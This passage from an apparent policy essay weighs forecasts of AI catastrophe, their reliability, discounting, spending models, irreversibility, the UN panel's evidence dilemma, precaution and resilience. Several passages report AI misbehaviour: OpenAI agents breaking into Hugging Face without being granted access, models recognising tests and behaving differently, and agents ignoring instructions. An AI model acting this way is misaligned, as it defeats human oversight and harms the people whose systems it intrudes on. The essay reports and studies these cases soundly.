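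The gap between 2 and 12 per cent matters less for premise 2 than it seems to, because even the lower figure supports the premise if the forecasts are at all informative. The same superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe of that size by 2100, so they thought AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause one, and few people consider nuclear war a negligible risk. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

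It is less clear what the figures measure. In the expected-value calculation for oversight, *p* was the chance of catastrophe if states rely on national rules alone. Participants in both studies instead estimated the chance given whatever governments end up doing, and some gave low numbers because they expected regulation to work. Some LEAP members likewise thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median member also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. If someone's estimate is only 2 per cent because they expect strong oversight, it is not a reason to do without oversight.

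For an earlier survey of AI researchers, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 per cent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

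A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked some of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high numbers. The question set no date, so the answers are hard to compare with forecasts for 2100.

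### From decades to years

These estimates depend heavily on when AI becomes able to do most human work. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

Since 2020, many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved from decades away to years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these forecasts for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the review, and its four human authors directed and checked the work.) The forecasts usually concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which the review defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although Metaculus uses an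 easier test than many definitions do. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared trends in computing power with estimates of what a human brain can compute and arrived at about 2050. Analysts who put newer data into such models now get about 2030. The review also reports that some heads of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years.

Researchers as a group have changed their forecasts less. In a large 2022 survey, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and a year later that date had moved up to 2047.

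LEAP's members also still expect highly capable AI to be decades away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked about a commercial AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

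There is some reason to be suspicious of how steadily these dates recede. In 2012 and 2013, the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave even odds by 2040, about 27 years ahead. The 2023 survey's date was 24 years ahead, and so is LEAP's. Müller and Bostrom had noted that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever people are asked. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a date that recedes by about a year every year seems to reflect habit more than evidence. The Metaculus forecast does not fit this pattern, since it went from fifty years ahead to seven.

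Not everyone has moved in the same direction. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AGI "a decade away".

The shortest timelines received wide public attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July said it might already be too late to prevent this. These claims are far more extreme than anything in the forecasting studies. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in LEAP put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1 per cent.

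Members of the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI pushed back at an event in New York that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, complained that people had long treated AI risk as either killer robots or nothing much, when the truth was more nuanced. Barral's employer sells AI, which may be a reason to discount her remark. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and has long argued that the danger is serious, also asked for more care. He distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence, on which experts still disagree.

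By that standard, the break-ins of summer 2026 are known facts, and every number in the table above is an extrapolation. The numbers still have some value, because some extrapolations are better than others and a few of the 2022 forecasts can now be checked.

### How the 2022 forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 9.3 per cent chance to the result AI achieved on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and experts had given it 21.4 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four such questions, superforecasters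 had given an average of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours. Sixty per cent was a reasonable answer to the question, but a forecaster who spread that probability over fifteen years would have put little of it on the first year.

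The superforecasters were more wrong than the experts about AI, but this only partly supports the view that the experts' 12 per cent is nearer the truth than the superforecasters' 2. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The median chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among the 78 superforecasters who replied, and from 2 to 6 per cent among the experts, of whom just over twenty replied. Faster progress should therefore raise the superforecasters' estimates about fourfold, which still leaves them far below the experts'. Much of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do, and accurate forecasts of exam scores are little evidence of good judgement about that.

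The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, it is a modest result for people whose views on 2100 influence policy debates.

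Those questions all resolved within about three years. There is much less evidence about forecasts over decades, partly because older predictions were often too vague to score, as a study by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out. One exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the research on superforecasters, writes in *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism* that the study undercuts the generalisation that accuracy falls the further ahead people look.

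However, Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately asked about things that rarely change, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". For example, a country without nuclear weapons in 1988 would most likely still have none in 2013. AI changes much faster, so although the study shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is not hopeless in principle, it gives little reason to trust such forecasts about AI.

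### Wording and self-selection

A small change in a question's wording can shift estimates of extinction risk by more than the difference between optimists and pessimists. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, their median answer was 5 per cent. It then asked for the answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples for scale, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 1 in 30 million.

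Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write "1 per cent" on a form that asks for percentages, because 1 feels like the smallest number available. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably be less affected, though nobody had tested them in the same way at the time. The effect is so large that even a much weaker version would matter.

Wording affects dates too. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, in a separate question, for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may be real, since a society can take a long time to adopt existing machines, but it is large for two descriptions that many readers would take to mean nearly the same thing.

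People also choose whether to answer surveys. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65 per cent of the people they invited from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, compared with 10 per cent of a Greek association of AI researchers. On average, the conference respondents put the probability of existential catastrophe at 24 per cent, and the Greek respondents put it at 6 per cent. Among the hundred most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their average was 8 per cent. The overall average of 18 per cent therefore depends heavily on who was keen to take part. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts had been to a meet-up of effective altruists, whose movement has a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

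An extreme case comes from Harvard, where in March 2026 Greg Kestin and Nate Soares polled the audience at a public talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60 per cent range, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median was in the 60–80 per cent range, although the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. Kestin and Soares say that the audience was self-selected and that they told people to assume companies would proceed largely unimpeded, an assumption the researchers were not given, so the poll is useful mainly as evidence of how easily newcomers change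 their estimates.

### Whether such numbers belong in policy

Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of the extinction statement, and Sayash Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of existential risk from AI, though not to such forecasting as research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a probability can supply one only if the forecaster can explain where it came from.

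They see three possible sources for a forecast. The first is past cases, which requires a *reference class*, a set of events similar enough to count. They reject two proposed classes, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because they think neither is evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. The second source is theory, and AI has no equivalent of the theory available for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, can extrapolate from those to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

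That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. The reasons participants wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone could produce, such as an AI cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold.

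Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions cannot show which forecasters to trust, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another also knows it but never forecasts below 1 per cent, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under a standard scoring rule. This is because their forecasts differ only for the one event in a hundred with a probability below 1 per cent, and even there the difference in score is tiny.

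The number depends on the set-up. Roughly a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and each event had a true probability below 1 per cent. But nobody has a record of a thousand resolved forecasts about rare disasters, so the practical conclusion is the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to join forecasting communities, and a common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side. If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, because earlier research found that domain experts forecast less well. But the two groups in the 2022 tournament have since turned out to be about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on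 AI.

Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus and previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues in a reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already relies on some view of the odds, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they call a risk "negligible". Stating the odds as a number makes that view clear enough to argue with and makes changes of opinion visible. In December 2021, as newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34 per cent. Their forecast had reached 45 per cent by 28 January, and it jumped to 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before Russia invaded.

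Research on foreign-policy forecasts supports the point about clarity. *Value of Precision* (2017) finds that replacing numerical probabilities with the broad verbal categories recommended to intelligence analysts consistently makes forecasts less accurate. The Ukraine example is weaker support than it looks. Troops were massing at a border and the question was weeks from being settled, so forecasters had plenty of evidence and soon learned whether they were right. Someone forecasting a catastrophe in 2080 has much less evidence and would have to wait decades to learn whether the forecast was right.

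Aryeh Englander made a different reply in the comments under the essay, on the site formerly called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which addresses what governments may do but not how likely the harm is.

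Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against treating 2 or 12 per cent as a measurement. A government that set a safety budget by multiplying such a figure by the value of eight hundred million lives would be overestimating how much it knew. But their argument doesn't show that the probability is negligible. It also applies less to smaller disasters. Forecasters can reason from many past cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, so LEAP's 62 per cent for an event with 50 deaths has firmer support than any estimate of extinction.

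### Choosing between 2 and 12 per cent

Even waiting until 2100 would not settle which group was right. Suppose someone starts out thinking the superforecasters' 2 per cent and the experts' 12 per cent are equally likely to be right, and no catastrophe happens. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 98 per cent chance and the experts 88 per cent. The ratio, about 1.11, would raise the person's confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50 per cent to about 53. It would take 28 such periods without a catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of that figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would favour the experts by 6 to 1, but it would come too late to be of much use.

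The tournament's organisers tried to get around this problem with *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters earn rewards for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. The median risk of catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 3 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five. But superforecasters owed their advantage in this scoring to predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so the lower figures might not mean that better judges worry less.

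Another approach is to look for earlier events that would change people's minds. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would shift their views the most. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group put the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. This suggests that they disagree more about timing than about whether AI is dangerous.

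Near-term indicators can still help, especially with timelines. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI systems completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first is easier to check from outside, because most information about the second stays inside the laboratories. METR already estimates the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

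How much an event should change someone's mind depends on whether they expected it. Hickman imagines an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. A person who put existential risk at one in a million and thought such an attack very unlikely might raise their estimate a thousandfold, while someone who expected the attack and started at 10 per cent would hardly change theirs. So it would help if people on both sides wrote down now what they expect to happen by 2030.

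Capability milestones will not be enough to settle the disagreement, because experts and superforecasters remained far apart even when both assumed that AGI would arrive. More useful evidence would come from how capable systems behave: whether newer models break rules less often than their predecessors in comparable tests, how quickly people notice and stop them when they do, and whether an incident ever kills anyone. The panel's experts gave a 50-death event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all by 2050, which works out at an overall chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031. Such an event would require many sceptics to explain why a far larger one would not follow, though it would not prove that one was coming.

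## Whether to act now on an uncertain and distant harm

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can know whether 2 per cent or 12 per cent was the better forecast of catastrophe. Premise 3 is that they should act now anyway. Some of its defenders multiply the probability by the loss and compare the result with the cost of acting. Others rely on arguments that do not require a precise probability, such as that some mistakes are irreversible.

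### Expected deaths and discounting

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill ten million people thirty years from now. The *expected value* of the loss is its size multiplied by its probability, here 100,000 deaths. The actual toll would be either zero or ten million, but the expected value helps us compare this risk with other dangers, such as a disease that is certain to kill 100,000 people.

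Many economists would also *discount* the deaths, or count them for less because they lie in the future. American regulators long used rates of 3 and 7 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a death thirty years away counts as 1/1.03³⁰, or about 0.41 of a death today. At 7 per cent, it counts as about 0.13.

| Chance of ten million deaths in 30 years | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
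| 1% | 100,000 | 41,200 | 13,100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 412 | 131 |

Discounting at 7 per cent divides the total by less than eight, while cutting the probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent divides it by a hundred. At 3 per cent, discounting would divide the total by a hundred only if the catastrophe were about 156 years away. So the probability matters much more than the discount rate for a harm that may come within decades, and the rate hardly matters for a harm only five years away.

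Economists who defend discounting point out that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. That is a good reason to discount money but not lives, because a rich person loses as much by dying as a poor one. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, derives the discount rate from the returns people demand on investments. If a project returns less than that, society could do more for later generations by investing the money elsewhere. Kenneth Arrow, another laureate, argued that people may reasonably give some priority to themselves, because treating all generations equally could oblige the living to save an intolerable share of their income.

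In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose work underlies the modern theory of discounting, called it indefensible to value later enjoyments less merely because they come later. The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed, arguing that distance in time, like distance in space, does not make a death less bad. Over long periods, the results of discounting lives become hard to accept. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 750,000 deaths two centuries from now.

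### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

A large enough loss can justify acting on almost any probability, and critics think this discredits the whole method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story called *Pascal's mugging*, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined in 2007. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal does not believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Someone could similarly defend almost any expense by claiming that it has a tiny chance of saving trillions of future people.

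Bengio replies that the case for worrying about AI does not depend on tiny probabilities or infinite losses. Researchers' median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5 per cent, which is not tiny, and many smaller disasters would also be unacceptable. This is fair, but the probability that matters for a policy is the chance that it prevents the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent and testing would cut it by a tenth, testing has a 1 in 500 chance of preventing it. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent, that falls to 1 in 100,000. Even then, testing that could prevent ten million deaths would prevent 100 in expectation, and regulators routinely deal with risks of that size. The reasoning begins to resemble Pascal's mugging only when the loss has no upper limit.

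The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that many estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated, including those that count future people. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad uses a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus the expected value of later ones, a total of *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

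The risk cancels out because a higher *r* means more danger to remove, but also that humanity would probably not last long afterwards. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century of human life. The value becomes astronomical again if the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Some people who worry about AI believe this, but Thorstad thinks they have given too little reason to expect it. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends oversight on behalf of trillions of future people, but much less of one for a government that wants to protect people already alive.

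### How much to spend

Economists have tried to work out what such a government should pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American regulators are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent, but grants that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount.

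In Jones's model, a society can give up some consumption to reduce a single risk of extinction. The main estimate rests on these assumptions:

- If nobody spends anything, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption.
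- Future benefits lose about 1 per cent of their value a year, and people not yet born count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life lowers the best amount to 8.3 per cent of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount is 5.9 per cent. Giving modest weight to future people, as if they were one generation the size of today's population, raises the best amount to 29.5 per cent.

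Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model ten million times with different values, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and in 65 per cent of the runs it was at least 1 per cent. But in 33 per cent of the runs it was nothing, because the risk was too low, or spending too ineffective, to justify even the first dollar.

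With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend falls to zero once the risk for the decade drops below roughly a quarter of 1 per cent. The superforecasters of 2022 gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05 per cent a decade, so the best amount would be zero. The AI experts' 3 per cent comes to about 0.4 per cent a decade, for which the best amount is roughly 5 per cent of GDP. This comparison is crude, because the risk may not be evenly spread, and because the forecasters expected some precautions while Jones's starting figure is for the risk without any. Still, it shows that the model cannot settle the dispute between the two groups, because its result depends on whose estimate is used.

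The model also depends on how much spending on safety reduces the risk, and Jones has no data on that. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid the question by asking what society would pay each year, forever, to guarantee a good outcome. With a 3 per cent discount rate, they find that it would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption, even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. Nobody can offer that guarantee, so their figure is an upper limit on what imperfect protection could be worth.

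One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, far more than testing frontier models would cost. A cheap measure that works unusually well could be worth its cost even where the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero, because the model uses a single, average level of effectiveness.

### Irreversible choices

Caution about an irreversible choice can make sense even when the probability of harm is unclear. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if better information is on its way, an irreversible choice has an easily overlooked disadvantage, because it removes the chance to use that information.

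For example, a developer might have to decide whether to let anyone download a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. Publishing them would bring benefits worth 10 units, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous ability that would do 80 units of damage. Publishing now is worth 10 − 8 = 2 units on average, so it looks worthwhile. If a year of testing would reveal any such danger, and the delay would reduce the benefits by 1 unit, the developer could wait and publish only if the model proved safe. That is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units on average.

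Waiting is much better in this example because the developer cannot take the weights back. If the developer could withdraw the model after only 5 units of damage, publishing at once would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 units, slightly more than waiting. As Bengio notes, developers can fix newly discovered weaknesses in a model they keep on their own computers, but not in copies that other people have downloaded. Waiting also helps only if the year of testing reveals something, because the delay itself loses the developer one unit.

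Jones cites a related result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if the harm it may do is irreversible. The result supports delay only when waiting provides information or protection.

Rules can be hard to reverse too. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that strict control of AI could permanently expand governments' power over what people may build and publish. One of their examples is encryption software, which the American government tried to restrict because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. The example supports their point that such controls can do harm, but it also shows that a country can undo them, whereas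 nobody could undo human extinction. A reasonable compromise is to prefer rules that are easy to reverse, such as agreements that expire unless governments renew them.

### The evidence dilemma

Laws and treaties also take time. The experts surveyed in 2026 saw about a 20 per cent chance of highly capable AI before 2039. A government that wanted a binding agreement in force by then would have to start by 2029 if negotiating and setting it up took ten years. Ten years may be optimistic, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. But governments that start early know less about what they are regulating. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology, argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody knows then what needs changing, and by the time people know, it has become expensive to change.

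The leading statement of the problem for AI comes from the July 2026 preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which has 40 experts and is co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa. The panel describes an *evidence dilemma*, citing the International AI Safety Report for the idea. Policymakers need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

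The panel first cites the pace of change. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

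Testing has not kept up with AI models. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and governments mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and many tests are now too easy to distinguish very capable models from even better ones. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. AI agents are even harder to assess, because they work for long periods without supervision and can affect one another in ways that single-agent tests miss.

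The panel says that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It also finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It does not cover military uses of AI because the General Assembly limited its mandate to civilian ones.

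Most of the report is about other subjects. The panel describes large benefits, such as predictions of the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which over three million researchers now use. It also discusses sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, the exclusion of most of the world's languages, and the concentration of computing power, of which it estimates 75 per cent is in the United States. It says scientists cannot yet tell whether AI's help with individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, or how AI will affect overall employment.

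The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests testing models in realistic environments, examining what happens inside them, and monitoring them after release, including through incident reporting. It says that governing under uncertainty is normal and that most of the necessary policy instruments already exist. But it also finds that the real-world effects of the more than 40 kinds of instruments in use are rarely measured. A government that acts early may therefore be uncertain about whether its policy works, as well as about the risks.

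At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel itself made no recommendations. When a reporter at the United Nations briefing asked why it had not called for an international body to examine models before release, Bengio answered that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

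Ressa told the same briefing that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists from very different backgrounds had to agree on it. That agreement is a good reason to trust the report's account of the present state of AI, but less of a reason to accept Guterres's conclusion, because the dilemma involves a danger on each side. Waiting is worse only if acting too late would do more harm than acting badly. The panel gives some support for this by noting that mistakes with AI are "not always reversible". In a statement published with the report (United Nations, 2026), Bengio put the burden of proof on the other side, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. No powerful technology comes with such a guarantee, so the lack of one is not enough to determine how much governments should do.

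An incident that summer illustrated the problem on a small scale. OpenAI's staff received a warning days before the panel published its report, but by the time they understood it, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Precaution

The *precautionary principle* is a general answer to the evidence dilemma, and it has weak and strong forms. In the weak form, which governments adopted for the environment at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. In the strong form, nobody may go ahead with a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe.

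Bengio leans towards the strong form. He writes that if countries could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI as capable as humans. Since they cannot, he wants them to invest in both safety research and political institutions.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has argued since the early 2000s that the strong principle is useless because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For example, developing AI may cause a catastrophe, but holding it back may delay medicines that would save lives. Cancer alone kills nearly ten million people a year, as many as the imagined catastrophe in the table. Strict rules could also push development into countries that take less care. People who appeal to the principle usually focus on one danger and overlook those their precaution would create.

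This objection works against the strong form but largely fails against the weak one, which only asks for protection whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When people cannot assign probabilities and one option has a much worse possible outcome than the others, it can be reasonable to avoid that option, as long as doing so does not sacrifice too much or create a comparable danger. Testing a model for a few weeks before release could meet these conditions, because researchers can keep using existing models in the meantime. A halt of many years would be harder to defend on this basis, because it could lead to a great many preventable deaths if AI's medical promise is real.

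### Resilience instead of control

Narayanan and Kapoor object to precaution for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will change society much as electricity and the internet did, gradually and with people in control of important decisions. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. They do not call nuclear war speculative, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

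They distrust the probabilities in expected-value calculations about AI policy. They also object that nobody knows the consequences of the policies, and that it is unclear how to put a price on lost freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favour *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over *nonproliferation*, which restricts who can obtain powerful AI. For biological attacks, resilience could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who never use AI. For cyberattacks, it could mean helping hospitals and power companies find their weaknesses before attackers do. Nonproliferation includes licences for building models and bans on publishing weights, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to become steadily more intrusive as training gets cheaper. They add that if many services depend on a few permitted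 models, one flaw could affect them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay answers *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which Thompson accepts their view of AI's economic effects but considers its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They reply that even controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If restrictions gain only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to strengthen defences.

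Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a few months can help a great deal if defenders use them to repair software. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have so far done little to build resilience, because it requires many agencies and industries to cooperate. Relying on resilience alone is therefore risky.

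Part of their 2025 argument fits poorly with an incident the following year. They expected that a system would have to prove itself in less important tasks before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, so a badly behaved one would fail early. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access. The incident did no catastrophic damage, and better security would have stopped it, which fits the case for resilience. Still, it shows that a system's access can depend on its own abilities as well as on its owner's trust.

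Resilience also has a limit, because people can recover from a disaster only if enough of them survive. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects more broadly that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and will then become capable enough to disprove any argument about what it cannot do. Governments cannot wait to find out whether this forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that policies can conflict, since encouraging open models would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

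### Measures that both high and low estimates support

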